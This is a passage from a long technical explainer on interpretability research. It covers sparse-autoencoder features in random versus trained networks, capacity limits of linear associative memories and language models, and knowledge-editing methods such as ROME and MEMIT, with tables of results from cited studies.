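The description score also did not reflect a fault in the autoencoder itself. For the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues tried autoencoders with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active at a time. These explained clearly less variance, but their description scores stayed about the same.

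### Why an untrained network has readable features

In layer 20 of the fully randomized 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responds to the token *Stark* in the place name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A feature in layer 12 of the step-0 model responds to *trainers*, whether the word refers to people, training devices or shoes. Both features are easy to describe because they respond to a token regardless of its meaning.

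An untrained network can produce such features because its embedding table already gives each token a fixed, arbitrary vector, and each layer only adds to that vector. Pythia has about 50,000 tokens, but the residual stream of its 6.9-billion-parameter model has only 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors can't all be at right angles. They nearly are, though, because two random vectors of length 1 in a space that large typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in size. Only one token occupies each position in the text, so these features are as sparse as possible. The network therefore has feature superposition before training. Each token also has its own row of weights in the embedding table, much as each feature of the pentagon had two weights of its own.

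Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the sparse structure they found in later layers. One is that the input already has this structure and random layers preserve it. If a vector is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a weight matrix gives a sum of the same features with new directions. For instance, applying any two-by-two matrix to the pentagon's hidden vectors moves the five directions, but the same list of active features still describes each vector.

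The other explanation is that random layers create sparse structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, along with random noise that had the same mean and spread. Autoencoders could reconstruct the sparse data with far fewer active features than the noise, but the difference was much smaller after both passed through a small random network with ReLU. Real word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more for Pythia. To the extent that the second is right, sparse structure in a layer's activations need not come from the text or from what the network learned about it.

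### Is the score at fault?

Several researchers in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* attributed the result to the scoring method. A feature that responds to one token is the easiest kind to describe, because "active on this token" predicts its activity almost perfectly. One reply pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar control on a one-layer model in 2023. With random weights, that model also had many single-token features. Other features responded to seemingly arbitrary selections of recognizable material such as computer code, and the Anthropic researchers could make little sense of them.

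The entropy results support this reply. In the randomized networks, features that responded to a wider range of tokens generally had worse descriptions. This tendency was weaker in the trained network, where some features responded to many tokens and still had good descriptions. One in layer 20 responded to the beginnings of surnames, such as *Dunham* and *Jolie*, and scored 0.90. What training adds may even lower the score, since the four features printed for layers 24 and 28 of the trained model average only 0.71.

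Heap and colleagues have moved towards this view. In their 2025 version, they suggested that many features reflect the statistics of the text and the network's architecture instead of learned computation. In the 2026 version, they say that the result does not imply that autoencoders fail to find meaningful features in trained models. The narrower claim is right, because two sets of features can have the same average score but very different contents. In the published abstract, they call the common measures "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommend using random baselines routinely.

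If the score is at fault, defenders of sparse autoencoders cannot treat a high score as a sign of learned structure. They need other evidence, such as the steering experiments, which do not rely on the score. Templeton and colleagues used the same kind of test to argue that Sonnet's features were easier to describe than its neurons. That comparison still stands, because the features and neurons came from the same trained model.

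Description scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied how the pipeline produces and tests descriptions, using four kinds of score on two models. They conclude that researchers cannot assume the scores reflect stable properties of the features. But the scores do carry some information. Within a trained GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among features that reappear in nearly every run as among those that rarely do.

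### Random directions in a trained network

Researchers can also reverse the control by using a trained network and a partly random dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, four designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. A good reconstruction therefore did not mean that the autoencoder had found the true features.

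They then turned to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and kept part of the autoencoder random. One variant had fixed random decoder directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third let each decoder direction move only slightly from its random start. For one common design at layer 12, the results were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
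| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. The variant with slight movement reached a description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. Only about 30 percent of the features with a random encoder scored above 0.7.

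Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons. Their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders on all the standard measures is therefore too strong for explained variance. The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so those two tests detect the difference less reliably.

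The most successful baseline is also only partly random. Each decoder direction had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A direction that meets this condition can still overlap by 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. The encoder was also trained. This baseline could therefore adapt considerably to the model, so its success does not show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

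On some tasks, learned features do much better than random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses features to match corresponding entries in different symbolic collections, including knowledge graphs and libraries of formal mathematics. The advantage disappeared when a random encoder replaced the learned one, although both had 131,072 features and nearly the same average number of active features. The comparison was imperfect because 11 percent of the random features were never active in the sample used to set the threshold.

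Researchers also disagree about which standard tests to trust. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight measures into *SAEBench*, the most widely used test suite, and warned that good reconstruction does not reliably predict performance on the other measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the suite and advised against two of its measures, both of which test the effect of switching off selected features. He found the remaining measures noisier than the field had assumed.

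### Measures that detect training

Token entropy separates trained from random networks, but it is a crude measure of abstraction. The control has the highest entropy because its features respond to many tokens for no discernible reason, so entropy is informative only together with a good description.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an autoencoder, and repeats the search on models with random weights. Its detection scores, for which 0.5 is again chance, differ clearly:

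| Model | Trained | Random | Features scoring at least 0.75 in the random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random models still score above chance. The paper attributes this to similarities between input embeddings that the random layers preserve, which is the first of the two explanations Heap and colleagues proposed.

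The directions in a dictionary can also show whether a network was trained, without any descriptions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares identically trained autoencoders on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and on a randomly initialized copy. It measures how unevenly the directions contribute to covering the activation space. For the random copy, the measure stayed between 1.0038 and 1.0065, close to its minimum of 1. The trained model's value was higher in all ten layers, so training an autoencoder does not by itself produce the unevenness found there. The result comes from a single pair of networks and may not hold generally.

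In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measure computation more directly. They train one autoencoder on the input to a component of the model and another on its output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. In a sparse Jacobian, most entries are near zero, so each output feature depends on only a few input features. In their experiments, the Jacobian was always substantially sparser for a trained network than for the same network with random weights, even with ordinary autoencoders. Adding a training penalty that favours sparse Jacobians widened the gap.

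Of these measures, the Jacobian is the most closely related to the weights, because it describes how a component's output responds to its input. Unlike description scores and explained variance, it provides evidence that training has organized the computation. But like a transcoder, it describes only the component's response, so it would not show whether stored items share weights.

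## How many facts a weight matrix can hold

To explain how language models store facts, several theorists have returned to the linear associator and asked how many items it can hold. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) represents a fact such as *Paris is in France* as a pair of embedding vectors, a key for the subject and a value for the answer. Both are random vectors of length 1 with *d* entries. The memory is a *d*-by-*d* matrix *W*, the sum of the outer products of value and key for all *N* facts.

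Nichani and colleagues use a test of recall that is easier to pass than Kohonen's, which required the matrix to return the stored value itself. They take the vector that *W* returns, calculate its dot product with every answer embedding on a fixed list, and choose the answer with the highest score.

### Ten thousand facts in a million weights

Suppose the memory stores *N* = 10,000 facts and its embeddings have *d* = 1,000 dimensions. When the memory receives a subject's key, that subject's own fact adds 1 to the score of the correct answer, because each embedding has an overlap of 1 with itself. Every other fact adds the overlap between its key and this key, multiplied by the overlap between its value and the correct answer. Two random vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.032, so each product is about 0.001 in size and may be positive or negative. The 9,999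 products mostly cancel, leaving noise of about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. In general, the noise is about √*N*/*d*.

A wrong answer's score is just such noise, without the 1. The highest of the 9,999 wrong scores will be about 0.4, so the correct answer easily scores highest. The chance that even one of the 10,000 facts is recalled incorrectly is about 0.14 percent, according to a rough bound from *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

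The same memory would be useless by Kohonen's standard, because the vector it returns is the right answer, of length 1, plus noise of length 3.2. But the noise has no preferred direction among the 1,000 dimensions, so its overlap with any particular answer is only about 0.1.

The matrix has 100 weights for each fact, but every weight is the sum of contributions from all 10,000 facts, each about 0.001 in size. These contributions also mostly cancel, so a typical weight is about 0.1 in size, roughly a hundred times the contribution of any one fact.

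This memory has both kinds of sharing, whereas the small associator and the pentagon each had only one. The facts share all the weights, and the 10,000 keys share only 1,000 dimensions, so the keys cannot all be at right angles. This packing is necessary because, as Nichani and colleagues point out, a matrix with orthogonal embeddings can hold only *d* facts. They call *W* a superposition of outer products and cite Elhage and colleagues for the word, although that paper is about activations and the claim about weights dates from the 1980s.

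### Why the limit follows the number of weights

The noise √*N*/*d* stays the same if *N* grows in proportion to *d*². With embeddings of 2,000 entries, the matrix could store 40,000 facts with noise of 0.1. It would have four million weights, again 100 for each fact.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, give a rough argument that does not depend on the outer-product rule. If the matrix is fixed and the embeddings are drawn at random, the correct answer to a given question is no more likely to score highest than any other, so it does so with probability 1/*N*. If the questions are independent, the probability that all *N* facts come out right is (1/*N*)^*N*, which equals *e*^(−*N* log *N*), where log is the natural logarithm. Adjusting the matrix's *d*² weights to fit the facts can offset this small probability, but storage should become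 impossible when *N* log *N* reaches some fixed multiple of *d*².

A layer can represent many more features than it has units because, as Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit into *d* dimensions grows exponentially with *d*. Among a million random directions in 1,000 dimensions, no two are likely to overlap by more than about 0.25. A layer of 1,000 units can therefore have a recognizable direction for each of a million subjects, as long as only a few are active at once. But storing one fact about each subject in *W* would raise the noise to √(1,000,000)/1,000 = 1, as large as the correct score. We therefore can't work out how many facts the next weight matrix holds about a layer's features by counting the features.

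### The exact limit

Giorlandino and colleagues wanted to find the maximum number of facts that any choice of weights could store. This is difficult to calculate because all the subjects share the same list of possible answers, so success on one fact is not independent of success on another. So they studied a simpler problem in which each subject has its own random list of wrong answers. In simulations, the two problems had nearly identical accuracy curves, score distributions and statistics of the learned weights.

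For the simpler problem, they found a sharp limit at *N* log *N* = *d*²/2 as *d* grows very large. Below it, some matrix almost certainly stores every fact, and above it none does. Barnfield and colleagues then proved the same limit for the original problem. The simple outer-product rule reaches only *d*²/8.

With *d* = 1,000, these formulas give about 46,500 facts for the best weights and 13,200 for the outer-product rule. These numbers are approximate because real capacity approaches the formula slowly. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices that stored somewhat more facts than the formula gives.

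Passing the facts through a hidden layer of *d*/2 units lowers the limit only slightly, from 0.50 *d*² to 0.46 *d*². Such a network has two matrices of *d* × *d*/2 weights, or *d*² weights in all, as before. With *d*/4 hidden units, there are half as many weights and the limit is 0.31 *d*².

The best weights do better than the outer-product rule because they distribute the correct scores differently. If the matrix with *d* = 1,000 has to store 40,000 facts, the outer-product rule produces noise of 0.2. The correct scores average 1, five times the noise, but they also vary by about 0.2. The highest wrong score for each question is typically a little over four times the noise. Roughly a quarter of the facts fail because their correct scores happen to be low or a wrong score happens to be high, while many others succeed by a larger margin than they need.

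Trained weights leave the distribution of wrong scores unchanged and place nearly all the correct scores just above the usual highest wrong score. No fact's score is much higher than necessary, so the matrix can hold more facts.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that this many facts can fit by repairing an outer-product memory. They store all the facts by the outer-product rule in most of the dimensions and reserve a small block of dimensions for corrections. For each of the few facts that fail or barely succeed, they add an outer product to the reserved block, just strong enough to correct it. They also show that above the limit, the conditions on *W* contradict one another. For a correct answer to score higher than a particular wrong one, a certain weighted sum of the entries of *W* must be positive. With too many facts, one can multiply these sums by positive numbers and add them up to get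 zero for every *W*, so they cannot all be positive.

### Bits per parameter

Selecting one answer from *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. At the exact limit, the best linear memory therefore holds about 0.72 bits per weight, and the memory with 10,000 facts holds 0.13.

Allen-Zhu and Li had already estimated by experiment, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), that language models can store about two bits per parameter. They trained models on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. Because the details were random, a model could know them only by memorizing them, and the researchers could calculate how much information that required. A birth date takes about 16 bits, and all of a person's details except the name take about 48, which about 24 parameters can store.

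Models stored two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and one bit when each appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, a model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the useless text. Two bits per parameter is therefore what a model can store under good conditions, and a model trained on ordinary text may store much less.

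Nichani and colleagues offered a theory to explain this proportionality. They studied a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which has attention weights that move information between tokens and feedforward weights that process each token's vector through a hidden layer. They proved that it can store a number of facts proportional to its number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors, in either set of weights. In their experiments, the model could still store the same facts when they shrank one set and enlarged the other. So we can't tell from a model's capacity where it stores facts.

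Later estimates vary with the task. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that memorized random labels.

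Basareh and colleagues object that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. For sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn the whole set perfectly. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of attention and feedforward weights grew with the square of that logarithm, far more slowly than the number of facts.

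But this count leaves out the embeddings, which were also trained. The embedding table has a row for each entity, and in these experiments the number of entities grew with the number of facts. If we include the table, the total number of parameters still grows slightly faster than the number of facts. Random facts contain too much information for the few other weights to hold, so at large sizes most of it must be in the embeddings. This result is consistent with the *d*² limit, which assumes embeddings that the memory cannot change. It also shows that a network may avoid crowding its weight matrices by storing facts in the embeddings of their subjects and answers.

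### Model size and topic frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 existing language models for signs of limited capacity. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated service checked whether the references existed and had the right details, and another language model judged their relevance. Smith co-founded the checking service, so his co-authors ran the comparison between the service and human raters, who agreed with it in 94 percent of their ratings.

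For 16 models that use all their weights on every token, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.81 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.35 on rural school dropout, which has 32. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the predictions are 0.26 and 0.04. Model size alone explains 42 percent of the variance, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60 percent.

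Smith and colleagues attribute the pattern to superposition. A model recalls a concept if the concept's signal exceeds the interference from other concepts. A larger model has more dimensions, so its concepts interfere less with one another, and more frequent concepts have stronger signals.

Adding dimensions to the matrix *W* could let it recall a rare fact that it stores only weakly. If training adds only 0.3 times the fact's outer product to the memory of 10,000 facts, the correct answer scores about 0.3 and usually loses to the highest-scoring wrong answer. More dimensions would reduce the noise in the scores, so the correct answer would score highest.

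But a memory with no interference could produce the same pattern. For example, a list with limited space could keep the most frequent facts and drop the rest. A larger list would also hold rarer facts. Smith and colleagues found that larger models correctly recall less famous papers, as both explanations predict. The median citation count of the recalled papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Nichani and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any memory with a fixed number of bits can perform, and a memory that keeps only the most frequent facts comes close to it.

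Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, may help distinguish interference in activations from limited storage in weights. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), total parameter count explained 67 percent of the variance in these models' factual accuracy, and the number of parameters used per token explained 41 percent. Smith and colleagues also found that total size fitted their results, and attributed this to interference. However, unused weights add no interference to the current activations, though they can still store facts. The results therefore fit a limit on storage better than a shortage of dimensions in the activations.

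The formula usefully summarizes which references models get wrong, but it is weak evidence for superposition of either kind. Smith and colleagues say that their theory motivated the formula but does not strictly imply it, and that they cannot separately test its assumptions about frequency and dimensions. The number of works on a topic reflects both how many facts there are to learn and how often each one occurs. Models of the same size also differed in quality by up to 0.23, which neither variable can explain.

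### Sharing and separability in a full memory

Whether facts must share weights depends on how a network reads its memory, as well as on how many bits it stores. A computer file could store each of 10,000 answers in its own 14 bits and waste almost no space. But to give a fact its own hidden unit, a network with *d* = 1,000 needs 1,000 weights to recognize the key and another 1,000 to produce the answer. At the exact limit, a linear memory of that width has about 21 weights per fact. A network anywhere near such a limit has too few weights to give each fact its own unit, so its facts have to share weights.

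Facts stored in the same matrix may still be separable. Subtracting one fact's outer product from the memory of 10,000 facts lowers that fact's correct score from about 1 to about 0. The correct scores of the other facts typically change by only 0.001, so their correct answers almost certainly still score highest. The repaired memory of Barnfield and colleagues is also a sum with a separate part for each fact, even just below the limit. As with the delta rule, finding a fact's part may require more than that fact's key and value.

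In the 10,000-fact memory, any change to *W* made to edit one fact also alters the vector returned for at least one other key, because the other 9,999 keys span all 1,000 dimensions. The strongest claim about weights, that no adjustment can change one item alone, is therefore true of the returned vectors. But an adjustment can change one answer alone, because small changes in the other facts' scores rarely alter which answer scores highest.

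These conclusions apply to a linear memory whose keys and values we know. A trained language model passes its keys through nonlinear layers, and nobody knows which outer products make up its weights. We can't tell from a capacity of two bits per parameter whether the model's facts can be removed one at a time. The only way to find out is to edit a fact in the weights and test the others.

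## Changing one fact in a language model

Experimenters can try to change one fact in a model and see what else changes, even if they don't know how the weights store that fact. If nothing else changed, the result would refute the strongest of the three claims about weights, that no item can change alone, but it would not refute weight-level holism.

### How ROME writes a new fact

Many later editing methods build on Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the activations that matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They ran a prompt such as *The Space Needle is in downtown*, then added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model tended not to give the right answer. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring single activations from the original run. Over 1,000 facts,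 restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name did much to recover the right answer. Most of this effect came from the layers' MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which are the feedforward weights.

An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first turns a token's vector into hidden-layer activations, and the second, *W*, turns those into the MLP's output. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a linear associative memory like Kohonen's, with the hidden activations as the key and the output as the value.

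Suppose the new fact is that the Space Needle is in Paris. The key *k*∗ is the hidden vector at the last token of *Space Needle*, averaged over short random passages that end with the name. The value *v*∗ comes from a search for an output vector that makes the model answer *Paris* without changing much what it predicts after *Space Needle is a*. ROME then replaces *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

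The added matrix is a single outer product, which is why the edit is called "rank-one". *C* is the sum of the outer products of many ordinary keys with themselves, so it records how strongly the hidden units are active and which are active together. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) reports that ROME computes *C* from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that return *v*∗ for *k*∗, *Ŵ* changes the outputs for those ordinary keys least, measured by total squared error.

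### The side effect on another key

When the edited matrix receives some other key *k*, its output differs from the old one by

(*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) × (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

The first factor is the change intended for *k*∗, and the fraction is the share of that change that *k* also receives, which is 1 when *k* is *k*∗.

In a hidden layer of two units, *C* might have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that the first unit is more active in ordinary text. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ then divides the first entry of a vector by 4. If *k*∗ is (1, 1) and *k* is (1, 0), the top of the fraction is 1/4 and the bottom is 1/4 + 1, which gives a ratio of 0.2. If the edit is meant to change the output for *k*∗ by (3, −1), the output for *k* changes by (0.6, −0.2).

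ROME achieves this by adding (0.6, −0.2) to the first column of *W* and (2.4, −0.8) to the second, which ordinary keys use less. The delta rule ignores *C* and would add (1.5, −0.5) to each column. This would also give *k* the full intended change, but it would change the outputs for ordinary keys more.

A shift of one fifth may have no visible effect, since a model's answer changes only when another answer scores higher. But five edits, each with a ratio of 0.2 and all in the same direction, would together move the output for *k* as far as a deliberate edit. If their directions are unrelated, the shifts partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.2 × √5, or 0.45, of the shift from a deliberate edit.

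### How clean a single edit is

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements that the model initially found unlikely. For each one, they checked whether the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether it kept the old answer for neighbouring subjects of which that answer is true. These are the results for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters:

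| | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Right answer kept for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the new fact | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning, here meaning further training on the new statement, ruined most of the neighbouring answers. ROME changed the same facts in the same model and lost only about four points. Most of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning itself, and doesn't show that the model's facts about similar subjects are inseparable.

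The edit is less selective about facts that share a subject. The key identifies the Space Needle, not its location, so the MLP uses nearly the same key for everything it supplies about the Space Needle at that token, and the ratio is near 1. Only ROME's choice of *v*∗ protects the other facts. The unit ROME changes in isolation is closer to the entry for one subject than to a single proposition of the kind that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had in mind.

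### Hu and colleagues' measurements

In *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), Hu, Cao and colleagues measured the ratio in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. They chose 128 facts that all the models could complete, recorded the key at the last token of each subject in every layer, and calculated the ratio for every pair of facts. With no overlap, the ratio between any two different facts would be zero.

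Hu and colleagues found nonzero overlaps between the keys for different facts in every layer of every model they tested. Most of the overlaps were slightly positive or slightly negative, but a few were large. In larger models, the distribution was more sharply peaked around zero, which they interpret as weaker superposition. They also found that in Llama 3 8B the keys were mostly near right angles only after multiplication by *C*^(−½), a step called whitening that evens out the activity of the hidden units.

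Some keys must overlap if *C* is computed from far more keys than there are hidden units. The root-mean-square ratio of a typical key to the others is then about 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of hidden units. This is about 0.018 for GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 hidden units in each MLP, and 0.008 for GPT-J, which has 16,384. The overlap can be spread thinly over many keys or concentrated in a few that are nearly identical.

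The largest overlaps in the first layer may have a simple cause. In GPT-J, seven pairs of facts have a ratio of 1.00 in both directions, and the next highest ratio is 0.13. One of the seven pairs is Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues infer that the two are closely related in the model, so that editing this layer to make French the native language of one would do the same for the other. But another of the seven pairs is *Windows 8.1* and *Mac OS X 10.1*, which come from different companies.

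The names in each pair end in the same letters or digits, and the keys come from the last token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel in each layer, so its first MLP receives only the current token's embedding, with no information about earlier words. Two names with the same last token therefore have the same key in that layer. If the paired names do share a last token, the overlap comes from their spelling and matters little to ROME, which works best in the middle layers.

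Hu and colleagues call superposition "the fundamental reason" why repeated editing fails. In their derivation, the error in the value of an old fact after *n* edits is the sum of *n* intended changes, each multiplied by its ratio. They say that this error grows linearly without limit, and they confirm that repeated ROME edits make GPT-J lose confidence in unrelated facts until it forgets them. But the total error grows linearly only if the individual errors point the same way. Since the ratios are both positive and negative, many of these errors should cancel, and one would expect the total to grow with the square root of *n*.

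The experiment also didn't vary the overlap while holding the method fixed, so it shows that repeated editing does damage, but not that overlap alone accounts for it. The ratio compares keys, which are activations. It therefore measures how much feature superposition in the hidden layer makes an edit to *W* change the outputs for other keys, but it doesn't show how *W* stored the old facts.

### Thousands of edits in a row

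Editing methods have improved considerably since then, and their results help distinguish the effects of overlapping storage from those of the editing method. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making the same kind of edit in Llama 3 8B. Sequential editing changes the weights for one fact at a time, starting each edit from the weights left by the last, while batch editing solves for all the changes together. The table also includes two other studies from 2026, but the tests differ between studies, so the outcomes are not directly comparable.

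| Method | Model | Edits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT and AlphaEdit, sequential | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | Editing success and general ability both collapse |
| Batch editing | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | Still effective |
| UltraEdit and RLEdit, in 200 steps | Llama 3 8B | 20,000 | Still effective, but collapse without running normalization |
| RoSE, facts about the same subject | Llama 3.1 8B | 20, then 40 | Overall score falls from 67.3% to 59.2% |
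| RoSE, facts about the same subject | Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | Overall score of 64.9% |

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers, while AlphaEdit restricts each change so that it leaves a sample of old outputs unchanged. Their collapse looks like the failure that Hu and colleagues describe. But overlap between keys is not enough to make editing fail, because batch editing starts from the same model, with the same overlap, and still works with five times as many edits.

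Liu and colleagues show that a sequential method can reach exactly the same weights as batch editing. Leaving out constants that set the priority of new facts over old ones, their rule is

*W*new = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ*A*⁻¹

Like the delta rule, it corrects the difference between the desired value and what the current matrix returns. *A* has the same role as *C*, but it also includes the key of every edit so far, so a new edit avoids disturbing the earlier ones. MEMIT keeps no record of earlier edits when used sequentially. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case change in the weights grows linearly with the number of edits for methods without a record, logarithmically for existing methods with one, and not at all for their own method.

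Each MLP in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 hidden units, so the keys of 10,000 edited subjects can be linearly independent. If they are, some matrix returns every new value exactly. It is harder to leave the model's other outputs unchanged. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) argues that over a long sequence of edits, an editor can neither insert every new fact exactly nor prevent all change to old outputs, and proposes balancing the two goals.

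UltraEdit and RLEdit rescale the quantities from which they compute each change, using averages over all edits so far. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that early edits made later ones more successful. They prove, under assumptions about how slowly the model drifts, that successive changes approach right angles to one another and stay limited in size. Changes at right angles interfere less with one another, just as keys at right angles did in Kohonen's memory.

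The RoSE results in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) show that editing several facts about one subject remains difficult. The facts have nearly the same key, so the edits conflict over the same output, and performance on Llama declines after a few dozen edits.

### Different weights for different questions

All these methods assume that a fact is stored in a location that an editor can find. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, question whether each fact has only one. They asked models for the same facts in several formats, which they call tasks, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgments.

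One experiment tracked OLMo 3 7B across 105 training checkpoints. If all tasks used one stored copy of a fact, a model that could state a fact such as the capital of France in one format should also be able to state it in any other format it could handle. The model failed to do so in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable cases.

Elhelo and colleagues then searched trained models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that matter for one fact in one task. They scored sets higher if removing them destroyed the target answer but spared other facts in the same task and the same fact in other tasks. They tested the sets on prompts they had not used in the search. In OLMo 2 7B, for facts about countries' official languages, removing such a set reduced accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the task, and accuracy elsewhere by at most 8 percent. The search kept the sets for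 different tasks apart, but the sets still hardly overlapped when they dropped that requirement.

This is some of the best evidence that parts of a model's knowledge are nearly separable, since removing one set of components damages one answer and little else. But it does not refute weight-level holism. The sets for one fact's tasks were disjoint, but the sets for different facts did not have to be, so facts about France and Germany may share neurons. Elhelo and colleagues also don't know how many other sets would work equally well for the same fact and task. Components for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were also harder to isolate than those for open questions.

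### The same weights for different articles

A study of German grammar found the opposite pattern. German has six singular forms of the definite article, and one form can serve several purposes. *Der*, for example, is used for the masculine nominative and the feminine dative and genitive. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) looked for weight changes that replace one article with another in a single grammatical setting, such as *der* with *die* in the feminine genitive. They trained a small network to find each change, and included examples from the other settings as cases where the article should stay the same.

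The changes also affected grammatical contexts they were not meant for. In GermanBERT, one change intended for the feminine genitive raised the average probability of *die* there by 1.85 percentage points, but also by 1.40 points in the feminine dative and 0.66 points in the masculine nominative. On text without articles, the probability rose by only 0.18 points. The shifts are small because the researchers kept the changes weak enough not to harm the model's general performance.

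They also compared the 1,000 weights that each change affected most. Among changes that swap the same two articles in different settings, the highest overlap between any two changes, averaged over six models, was 75 to 90 percent, depending on the articles. In a control group of changes involving different articles, it was 39 percent. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on memorized associations with the words themselves rather than purely on a rule of gender and case.

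The study is good evidence that weights are shared, but weak evidence that what they store can't be changed separately. The items in the linear associator would overlap by 100 percent on this measure, yet one can remove each of them separately. Any change that turns *der* into *die* may also have to act on weights the model uses to produce those two words in any grammatical setting. Articles also follow a system, so a change may spread to related settings because the model has learned something general, like the rule that could account for Network A's sixteen answers.

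### Override or replacement

A clean edit doesn't show that the old fact is gone. ROME leaves the old matrix in the sum and adds a correction that outweighs it for one key. In a linear memory where a fact has only one key, overriding the fact gives the same weights as deleting it and then storing the new value. For item 2 of the linear associator, either method adds a total of (*v*new − *v*₂)*k*₂ᵀ to the eight weights.

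The difference appears when a second key also retrieves the old fact. Suppose the memory stores the same value under two keys at right angles, one for each way of asking a question. Editing the value under the first key doesn't change the value under the second, so asking the other way still returns the old answer.

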